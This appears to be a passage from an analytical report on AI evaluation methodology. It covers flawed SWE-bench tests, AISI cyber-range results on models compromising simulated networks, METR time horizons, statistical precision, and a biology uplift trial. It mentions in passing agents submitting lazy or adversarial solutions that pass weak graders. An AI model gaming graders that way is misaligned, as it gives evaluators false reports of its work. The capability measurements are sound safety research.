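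Models can therefore pass some "broken" tasks, so dividing the score by the share of sound tasks does not correct it, since 80.3 divided by 0.7 is about 115%. The evaluator has to rescore the models on the sound tasks alone. That takes little work if the results for individual tasks are on file, and it would show whether the leading model is at 70% or close to 100%. If it is at 70%, a cleaned-up Pro could still rank models, as its 482 tasks would make it nearly as large as Verified. OpenAI instead withdrew its recommendation without naming a successor. This is defensible, since some models had also seen a few of the answers, but it leaves the easier option untried. Nadgir and colleagues found faults in a larger share of CORE-Bench and repaired it.

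### Why the fault survived the replacement

OpenAI attributes the problems in both benchmarks to their source material. Developers write issues, fixes and tests to work together, and they settle many details in discussions that the agent never sees. A pull request's tests are written to check one particular change, so they can reasonably call a new function by name. They become unfair only when an evaluator uses them to grade an agent that hasn't been told about that function.

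Verified removed problems whose tests and descriptions did not match, while Pro rewrote the descriptions to match the tests. Neither wrote new tests, so both relied on reviewers to notice every mismatch, and longer tasks probably gave reviewers more to miss. Suppose each detail covered by the tests has a 3% chance of being missing from the description. A task with five such details would have a 14% chance of at least one mismatch, and a task with 12 would have 31%. The measured shares, 16.4% for Verified and around 30% for Pro, fit this explanation, although OpenAI selected the tasks for its two audits differently.

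Tests from pull requests can still be good enough for comparing agents. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a benchmark built from 65 of the data company's own pull requests and graded by the original tests. Snowflake wants to know which agent works best on its code, so a faulty test does little harm if it affects every agent equally. The company also put each task through 11 automatic checks and an adversarial review, and had the people who wrote the changes validate the available tasks. But the best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts, which leaves little room to compare better ones.

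### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI was judging tests on which its own models compete. It chose which 138 Verified problems to audit by looking at where o3 failed, so the audit was likely to find faults that had lowered OpenAI's scores and miss faults that had lowered its rivals' scores. A fairer sample would have included problems that other companies' models failed. OpenAI also stood to gain from leaving Pro. Its Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro but between 64 and 84 on other tests, according to Artificial Analysis results reported by The Decoder. The retraction appeared in the week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

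There is better evidence that the faults are real. OpenAI published evidence of contamination in its own model and had to retract its own advice. Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro three weeks earlier for a different reason. Datacurve, which makes coding tasks, audited Pro and reported that its graders produced 8% false passes and 25% false failures. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes this as wrong verdicts on roughly a third of the attempts Datacurve reviewed. Datacurve also had an interest, because it was launching a competing benchmark, but its audit came before OpenAI's and reached a similar conclusion. The exact share of broken tasks is less certain. OpenAI published its reviewers' ratings for all the problems it examined in 2024, and publishing the ratings from both later audits would let outsiders recheck the verdicts.

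### Tasks written for the purpose

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. Datacurve's DeepSWE, released in May 2026, is one such benchmark. Epoch AI describes it as 113 new tasks in 91 projects, each task with a hand-written grader that checks what the software does rather than how the agent wrote it. Nobody has submitted the solutions to those projects, so models are less likely to have trained on them.

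When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. A buyer relying on the index would have changed their mind about which product was better, even though both products were the same as before. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

New graders can also be faulty, so they need testing too. *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) starts with the most basic check, whether each reference solution passes its own grader. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tests its graders more thoroughly. It has 100 tasks written by practising engineers, and for each one the reference solution must score 1 and the untouched code must score 0. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader must also classify other prepared solutions correctly. Some are valid alternatives, which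 would expose an overly strict test, and others are lazy or adversarial, which would expose a test that checks too little. Pro's graders went wrong in both of these ways, and an evaluator could run the same checks on an old benchmark.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on Pigott's benchmark and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Pigott chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current leading models, so neither score is an estimate of how often a model would succeed at ordinary work.

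The main drawback of purpose-built tasks is that they are expensive, so there are few of them. DeepSWE has 113 tasks and ExpertCrowd-SWE has 100, compared with 731 in the public part of Pro. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), whose tasks are far longer, has only 20, so each task is worth five points. All else being equal, the margin of error with 100 tasks is about 2.7 times as large as with 731.

Snorkel AI tries to avoid fixed tests by having an AI agent write tests for each submitted solution, following instructions from experts. This allows shorter, more natural requests and should reject fewer unusual solutions. However, two models no longer take exactly the same test, so the evaluator has to check that the agent is equally strict with both.

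### Expert grading and its cost

OpenAI also points to GDPval, its own evaluation of professional work. Experts in each field write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. Reviewers can accept a repair the task's author didn't anticipate, or reject one that passes every test but only partly solves the problem. OpenAI calls the approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

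Expert grading takes time for every attempt, whereas most of the work in automated grading is writing the program. Suppose an engineer needs eight hours to write and check a grader for one task, and half an hour to grade an attempt by hand. The program saves time after 16 attempts per task. Pigott ran seven models five times each, for a total of 3,495 scored attempts, which would have taken about 1,750 hours to grade by hand at that rate. A company choosing between two products with three attempts each would need only six attempts per task, so it would do better to have reviewers grade them.

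Reviewers also disagree, as the engineers did in the Pro audit and the maintainers did in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). For a public ranking of many models, a sensible compromise is to grade every attempt with a program and have experts regrade a random sample of passes and failures each time a much stronger model is released. Such a sample would probably have exposed Pro's faults long before scores reached 80%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a random sample of 20 has more than a 99% chance of including at least one broken task, and would include six on average.

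## Replacing isolated tasks with long sequences

SWE-Bench Pro required longer repairs than SWE-bench Verified but kept the same kind of task and grader. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made a bigger change to its evaluations of hacking ability. AISI wanted to know whether a model could carry out a whole attack on a company's network. Its older tests could not have shown this even if improved, because they scored one skill at a time.

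### From single challenges to a simulated network

AISI has tested the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023. It started by questioning chatbots and moved on to "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, as AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

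A real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has a planned route of 32 steps to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The range replaces the short challenges rather than refining them, because it changes the task format, the unit of scoring and the setting.

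Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of ten attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of either rate, but they show that the model can finish.

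### Estimating the whole from its steps

An evaluator might hope to avoid building a range by testing each step separately and multiplying the results. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. For 32 steps, this gives:

| Success per step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
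| 98.4% | 60% |

On this calculation, a model would go from 3 completions in 10 to 6 in 10 if its success rate per step improved by only about two percentage points. An improvement that small would be hard to detect with short tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, or 350 attempts in all. If a model passed 96% of 350 independent attempts, the margin of error would be about two points either way, so its calculated chance of finishing 32 steps could be anything from 14% to 52%.

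More short tasks would narrow that range, but the formula would still treat every step as equally hard. If that were true of The Last Ones, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95% per step, and it should have finished about one attempt in five. It finished none of ten, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time if the steps were equally hard. This is weak evidence that a few steps are much harder than the rest. Another hint is that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

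A few hard steps can make an average success rate misleading. On a 32-step task, a model that always passes 31 steps and passes the other one 30% of the time averages 98% per step. It will finish 30% of its attempts, whereas a model that passes each step 98% of the time would finish about half.

### Why the steps are not independent

In a range, an agent can usually retry a step it fails, and it may find another way around a step it can't do. Multiplying the success rates of single tries would miss both effects. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on each try. With one try per step, it would finish 32 steps about once in 90,000 attempts. With three independent tries per step, its success rate per step rises to 97.3% and its chance of finishing all 32 rises to 42%. Retries may be one reason why models kept completing more steps as AISI let them use more text, up to 100 million tokens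 per attempt.

Failures can also have a common cause. Suppose an agent keeps track of its plan in half of its attempts, where it succeeds at 99% of steps, and loses track in the other half, where it succeeds at 80%. Its average success rate per step is 89.5%, which would give it a 3% chance of finishing the task if the steps were independent. It actually finishes 36% of the time, because it completes about 72% of the attempts in which it keeps track of its plan and almost none of the others.

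Other effects make the calculation too optimistic. A short task starts from a clean state, but in a sequence the agent's earlier mistakes affect later steps. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, says in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on individual tasks but then fail to put them in order or to fix errors they have caused. This kind of failure seems likely to make single-task tests overestimate what a model can do, although Irregular concludes that they underestimate the risk. Such tests underestimate a model's ability when retries and alternative routes matter more. An evaluator can't tell from the short tasks which effect is larger, so no standard correction will convert a short-task score into a long-sequence score.

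Results from both kinds of test show that scores on short tasks are a poor substitute for scores on long sequences. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence for this comparison because it has few of them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports similar success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol (94%) and GPT-6 Astra (100%) on single network tasks, but on scenarios with many stages they averaged 27% and 59%.

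### What partial credit preserves and distorts

Until April 2026, no model had completed The Last Ones, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown no progress. Only the number of steps completed could show it, and that count gave AISI some warning that a full completion might be near.

But average step counts are easy to misread. They make Mythos Preview look moderately better than Opus 4.6, when the important difference is that Mythos Preview could finish the sequence. Its April average of 22 combines three attempts that finished, at step 32, with seven that averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The three completed attempts account for about four of the six steps between the two models' averages.

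The count also depends on how the designers divided the route. If they had split one easy step into four, every model that got past it would have scored three steps higher. Completing 16 of 32 steps also doesn't mean a model is halfway to being dangerous, since the remaining steps may be harder.

A model that stops early leaves the later steps untested. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. The model got stuck in sections involving ordinary computer systems, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial ones. A month later, the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

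### Two scores on OSWorld 2.0

Desktop work raises the same problem. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. One task is to file an expenses claim. The agent has to read the guidelines, match receipts to bank records, deal with an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

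The original OSWorld scored each task as pass or fail. XLANG Lab considered this too coarse for long tasks, because an agent that missed one final check would get the same score as an agent that did nothing. OSWorld 2.0 therefore has an average of 27 checkpoints per task and reports two figures, the share of tasks with a perfect score and the average score over all 108 tasks. These definitions come from *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests a different harness on the benchmark. The results below come from XLANG Lab's paper, except for those of Qwen-CUA-Max, which *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported two months later.

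| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.5 matches Opus 4.7 on partial score, but Opus 4.7 finishes noticeably more tasks. XLANG Lab found that using more computation mostly increased partial credit, which all the strong agents earned with fairly little computation. Finishing was much harder, and no model in its analysis by task length finished any of the longest tasks, those over 163 minutes. The agents devoted less than 7% of their effort to recovering from and repairing mistakes, which may help explain why a small early error so often spoiled the result.

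OpenAI has since reported a partial score of 72.6% for a later model. The comparable figure is 54.8%, which gives a gain of about 18 points, provided that the harness and budget were similar. Comparing the new score with the 20.6% in the June paper, which is not a partial score, would wrongly suggest a gain of 52 points. Readers also can't calculate the later model's completion rate from its partial score, because an average of 72.6% could mean that it finished 72.6% of the tasks and scored nothing on the rest, or that it got 72.6% of the way through every task and finished none.

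OSWorld 2.0's partial score also means something different from a step count in The Last Ones. The steps in AISI's The Last Ones follow a planned order, so the count shows how far a model got. For OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab checks the computer's final state against all the checkpoints, in no fixed order, so that agents can take different routes to the same result. An agent with half the credit may have reached the end but made mistakes throughout.

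A company that wants an agent to file expense claims without supervision should use the completion rate, because a claim that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints may still be for the wrong amount. If employees will check and finish the agent's work, partial progress also has some value.

### Adding defences to the range

The Last Ones tests models on a weakly defended network. It has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company networks of this kind, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

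AISI's next step was a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had succeeded in every completed attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the range, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it.

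Removing the planted route made the test more realistic, but without one AISI can't count how many steps a model completed. The success rates alone don't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came, or which of the two Astra models is better. The Astra models do differ in cost, with a median of $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

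Zero Energy included automatic protection software but no people or AI systems to respond to an attack. It was also smaller and tidier than most real networks, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI calls the results a floor because a better harness or a larger budget could improve them. That is reasonable for this simulated network from that starting point, but the results may not be a floor for a real company, where defenders might stop an attack that succeeded in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes an official at the National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the range, as saying that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

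### Keeping the short tasks for diagnosis

AISI kept its short tasks when it built the ranges. It still uses them to track trends because it has many of them and has timed human experts on more than a third. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years, although it knows that this understates what models can do. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. In *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular also recommends writing harder single tasks alongside scenarios.

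Short tasks can also help explain a failure in a long one. When GLM-5.2 stalled, AISI could not tell from the step counts whether the model lacked a particular skill or had failed to sustain a long plan. An evaluator could find out by turning the next step into a short task, with the earlier work already done correctly. If the model passes, it has the skill and the problem lies in the sequence, whereas repeated failure means it lacks the skill.

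On Irregular's single tasks about avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so Astra's much better results on the long scenarios probably came from something other than skill at avoiding detection. A range without defenders hardly tests that skill, which is a good reason to add defenders before drawing conclusions about well-protected companies.

An agency deciding whether to restrict a model that might attack networks should base the decision on whether the model completes full sequences, and use the number of steps it completes as an early warning. Running the short tasks first can save effort, because a model that fails most of them after many tries is unlikely to finish a range. Building the range is most of the expense, since a full attempt at The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 cost AISI only about $85.

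## When realism costs more precision than it is worth

AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range, so it has only a few ranges but dozens of short tasks. Most evaluators face a similar trade-off, because a budget for hundreds of simple tasks may cover only 20 realistic ones. With so few tasks, luck has a large effect on the score, so a realistic test can estimate real performance less accurately than an artificial one.

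### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide the error of an estimate into bias and variance. Bias is how far off the estimate would be on average if evaluators could repeat the whole test many times with new tasks. Variance measures how much the result would change from one repetition to the next. They combine as

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The square root of the mean squared error gives the typical size of the error in percentage points.

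Suppose an agent succeeds at 40% of a company's real jobs. A simple test with 500 items is too easy, so the agent's expected score on it is 50%, a bias of 10 points. The variance of a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which for the simple test is 0.25/500, or 0.0005. Its typical error is therefore √(0.10² + 0.0005), or 10.2 points. A test made of 20 real jobs has no bias, but its variance is 0.24/20, or 0.012, so its typical error is 11.0 points. The simple test is slightly more accurate, and the test of real jobs would need 23 jobs to match it.

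Almost all of the simple test's error is bias, so adding items to it is pointless. With 5,000 items its typical error would still be 10 points. The number of real jobs needed to match it depends heavily on the size of the bias:

| Average score on the simple test | Bias | Typical error of the simple test | Real jobs needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5 points | 5.5 points | 81 |
| 50% | 10 points | 10.2 points | 23 |
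| 60% | 20 points | 20.1 points | 6 |

Testing on six real jobs gives an estimate as good as that of the badly biased test in the last row, but an estimate that is typically wrong by 20 points is of little use.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows the bias, in which case they could subtract it. In practice they have to estimate it, and this is often the best use of a small rich sample. Suppose the simple test scores too high only because its automatic grader accepts some bad work, and that an expert would reject a fifth of the passes and accept none of the failures. If an expert regrades 20 of the 500 attempts, the evaluator can take the share of those 20 that the automatic grader wrongly passed and subtract it from the score on all 500. The typical error of the corrected score is about 7 points, smaller than that of either test alone, because the two graders agree on most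 attempts and the gap between them varies less than the expert's score does. This works only when both graders can judge the same attempts. If the realistic test has different tasks, the evaluator has to measure its score directly.

### Comparing two models

If two models' scores have the same bias, subtracting one score from the other cancels it. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points on the simple test and about 15 on the rich test. The rich test would need about 480 tasks to be as precise as the simple one.

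Suppose one model succeeds at 40% of real jobs and another at 50%, and the simple test overstates both rates by 10 points. The simple test would rank the worse model first less than once in a thousand tries. Testing on the 20 real jobs would do so about one time in five and produce a tie about one time in ten. A buyer who only needs to know which model is better should use the simple test, even though both of its scores are too high.

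The simple test's bias may differ between the two models, as METR's comparison of tests with maintainers suggested for GPT-5 and the Claude models. In this example, the simple test is still the better way to compare two models unless its biases for them differ by more than about 15 points. With 100 real jobs, the rich test's standard error would fall to about 7 points, and the rich test would become the better choice if the biases differed by about 6 points.

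### Related tasks and repeated runs

These calculations treat every task as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one document. A model that misunderstands the document may fail them all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that allow for such groups. In the simplest case, where every group has *m* tasks and any two results in a group have correlation *r*, *n* tasks give only as much precision as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones.

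If the 500 simple items come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, they provide as much information as about 179 independent items. The typical error in estimating real performance rises only from 10.2 to 10.7 points, because most of it is still bias. If the 20 real jobs come from five projects, four from each, the same correlation makes them equivalent to 12.5 independent jobs, and their typical error rises from 11 to 14 points. Evaluators often take realistic tasks from a few projects because setting up each project is a lot of work, so this problem is common in tests that already have few tasks.

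Running a model several times on each task is cheaper than writing new tasks, but it adds less precision. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it passes the mixed ones half the time. With 20 such tasks and one run of each, the standard error of its pass rate is 11.2 percentage points. Six runs of each, the number METR uses, reduce it only to 9.5, and no number of runs can reduce it below 9.1. Running 120 different tasks once each would reduce it to 4.6.

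### What ten runs can show

Repeated runs are more useful when the question is about one particular task. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts. By a standard method, the Wilson interval, this is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from roughly 11% to 60%. A more cautious method gives 7% to 65%. The table shows Wilson intervals for other results, at 95% confidence:

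| Share of runs that succeed | Plausible success rates after 10 runs | Plausible success rates after 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–28% | 0–4% |
| 30% | 11–60% | 22–40% |
| 60% | 31–83% | 50–69% |
| All | 72–100% | 96–100% |

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. Two equally good models would differ by at least three completions about one time in four, so this result is weak evidence that the newer version is better.

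Whether ten runs are enough depends on the question. Three completions may be all an agency needs to decide on restrictions. Zero completions would have been much less informative, because a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts would still fail all ten about 6% of the time.

An evaluator who wanted to know Mythos Preview's success rate to within 10 points would need about 80 attempts. AISI paid about $85 for a full attempt with Claude Opus 4.6, and at that price 80 attempts would cost about $7,000, far less than building another range. The result would be a good estimate of the model's success rate on that network, but not on others.

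High reliability is especially hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at more than 99% of some kind of task, an evaluator needs 299 successes in a row on different tasks. METR says it doesn't report the length of task that models complete 99% of the time, partly because of the number of tasks required and partly because a few broken tasks would distort the result.

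### The precision of METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is a measured case of the same problem, because the suite has to include tasks that take people many hours. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's results. In its original version the curve is

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, and *α* and *β* are the values that best fit the model's results. The chance is 50% when *t* = 2^(*α*/*β*), and this time is the horizon. The fit is reliable if the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of the horizon, some of which the model can do and some of which it can't.

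In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose only from 4.8 hours to 5.3, but its 95% interval narrowed from 1.8–21 hours to 2.8–12 hours. The additional long tasks made the estimate much more precise, but the upper limit was still more than twice the estimate.

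Long tasks also make it harder to measure *t*. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26. Across the whole suite, 29% of tasks lack valid measured times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically has about four people attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For 31 tasks of at least eight hours each, four full attempts per task would take at least 992 hours of skilled work. Nguyen and Fithian also count only 79 families of related tasks among the 228, so the suite contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. METR gives large families less weight to account for this.

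The intervals widened as models reached the top of the suite. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66. The upper end is 13 times the lower, or 3.7 doublings. METR estimates that the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, so the uncertainty about this one model equals 16 months of progress. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the results gave little evidence of where its ability ended.

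METR estimated the horizon of the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR now describes measurements above that length as unreliable. A model that could do exactly half of all such tasks would complete at least four of a random five nearly one time in five. The lower end of the interval is more useful because it is good evidence that Mythos Preview can do software tasks that take a person a full working day.

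The choice of statistical method also matters more when so few difficult tasks are left. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

METR has since begun to replace the suite. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that, according to Newsroom America, adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. This raises the suite's ceiling, but Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate. METR will therefore have to keep choosing between longer tasks and precise measurement.

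### Errors that cancel in the trend

A shared bias also cancels in a trend, so the growth of time horizons is easier to measure than their length.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by reanalysing METR's data. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals for individual models by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The source is a blog post by one pseudonymous analyst, with code written mostly by AI, but the code is public and the result is what one would expect from the arithmetic. The analyst could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change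 the doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem. Equal steps on METR's graph would not represent equal gains in ability even if every horizon were exact. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better than the line did. They found that tasks become only slightly harder for AI models as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

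### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Language models do well on written biology tests, and governments worry that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give such help in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

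The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without a model is 6.6%, the true rate with one could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 17%.

Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have been enough. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. An 80% chance would have required about 400 people in each group and about 125,000 hours of laboratory time instead of about 24,000.

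The researchers recovered some precision by fitting one statistical model to all five tasks, on the assumption that the benefit is related from task to task. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the same model narrowed the interval from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35. (The repeated upper limit of 2.62 is a coincidence.) The narrower interval depends on the assumption, which may introduce bias, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. This makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis of the same precision.

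Partial progress was also informative. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. In cell culture, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner on average. As with AISI's step counts, tracking intermediate steps gives more information from a realistic trial for little extra effort. But a person who gets further and still fails has not made a virus, so these results do not replace the main result.

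### What the trial can rule out

The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied beginners' success on a typical task by more than about 2.6. This limit is useful because it could not have been derived from written tests, on which Hong and colleagues note that leading models outperform experts. An official who feared a tenfold effect would have good reason to worry less about those models and those users.

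The trial's intervals include a doubling of success, about the effect the researchers originally planned to detect, as well as no effect and a harmful one. The trial therefore does not show that the models were useless, but someone who would act on a 50% increase in success learns very little from its main outcome.

The limit also applies only to conditions like those of the trial. Two in five of the people with access to models never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and better training might have made them more successful. But participants did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a complete project, which would have been harder. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Newer models had also appeared by the time they published the trial in February 2026. A slow test is more likely than a quick one to produce results about models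 that people have stopped using, which is another source of bias when the question is about today's models.

### Precise answers to the wrong question

Critics of simplified tests can reply that a precise answer to the wrong question is worth little. Witkin's objection to METR's unrealistic tasks is of this kind. If he is right, narrower intervals would make the benchmark more misleading because readers would trust it more.

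Naam quantifies this objection. He calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmark scores give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Sampling error would be a small part of the discrepancy, since the upper limit of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was only 2.3 times the estimate. However, unrealistic tasks don't account for all of the discrepancy either. Naam's comparison relies on projections beyond what METR has measured, and he acknowledges that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which alone could account for most of the gap.

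Data from real work can mislead too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a team gave agents equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the average would be 52%. If it then gave them three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. A fixed benchmark keeps the mix of tasks the same, so it can be better for measuring change even when its tasks are less realistic.

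A small realistic test is better than a large simplified one when the decision depends on the level of real performance and the simplified test may be far off. A company that needs a 25% acceptance rate to break even learns more from 20 of its own jobs than from 500 artificial ones if the artificial score could be wrong by 30 points. The realistic test is also better when the simplified test's bias favours one model over another by more than the difference the buyer cares about. The simplified test is better when its bias is about the same for every system, as it may be in a ranking or a trend, or when a small expert sample can correct the bias.

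A wide confidence interval is acceptable if every value in it leads to the same decision. Evaluators can check this before they pay for a realistic test. If the success rate is about 40%, a margin of error of 10 points requires about 92 independent tasks, while 20 tasks give a margin of about 21 points. A company that would buy the agent at any success rate above 15% could use just 20 tasks if it expects a score near 40%. If the company requires a success rate of at least 35%, it should pay for more tasks or use those 20 to correct the results of a larger, simpler test.

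## When realism hides the cause of a result

Adding tasks to a realistic test makes its score more precise, but it doesn't show why a system failed. Real settings contain influences that the evaluator did not choose. SWE-bench's tests, for example, came from real software projects and included details that only the original developers knew. When several such influences act at once, the evaluator may be unable to tell which produced the score. Psychologists had a long debate about this problem after some proposed studying memory outside the laboratory.

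### The dispute over everyday memory

Memory researchers traditionally had volunteers learn lists of words or nonsense syllables and counted how many they could recall. At a 1978 conference, Ulric Neisser complained of psychology's "thundering silence" on questions that interest everyone else, such as why people remember so little of early childhood and why they forget appointments. According to *Memory metaphors and the real-life/laboratory controversy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996), he dismissed a century of laboratory research as largely worthless for answering the important questions about memory.

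Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, replied that a lifelike method does not guarantee that a result will hold elsewhere in life. They agreed that a lifelike method with general results would be best, but they argued that if researchers have to give up one, it should be the lifelike method, just as chemists use test tubes instead of watching dough rise in bakeries.

One example is early research on emotion and memory. Psychologists who asked people about real events, such as a Christmas holiday, typically found that they remembered pleasant things better than unpleasant ones. Those who used material made in the laboratory found that people remembered both kinds better than neutral material. The studies of real events seemed more relevant, and their results fit the popular theory that people repress unpleasant experiences. But people may also recall pleasant events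 more often afterwards, which would strengthen those memories. The researchers could not separate the two explanations because they had no control over what people did between the holiday and the test.

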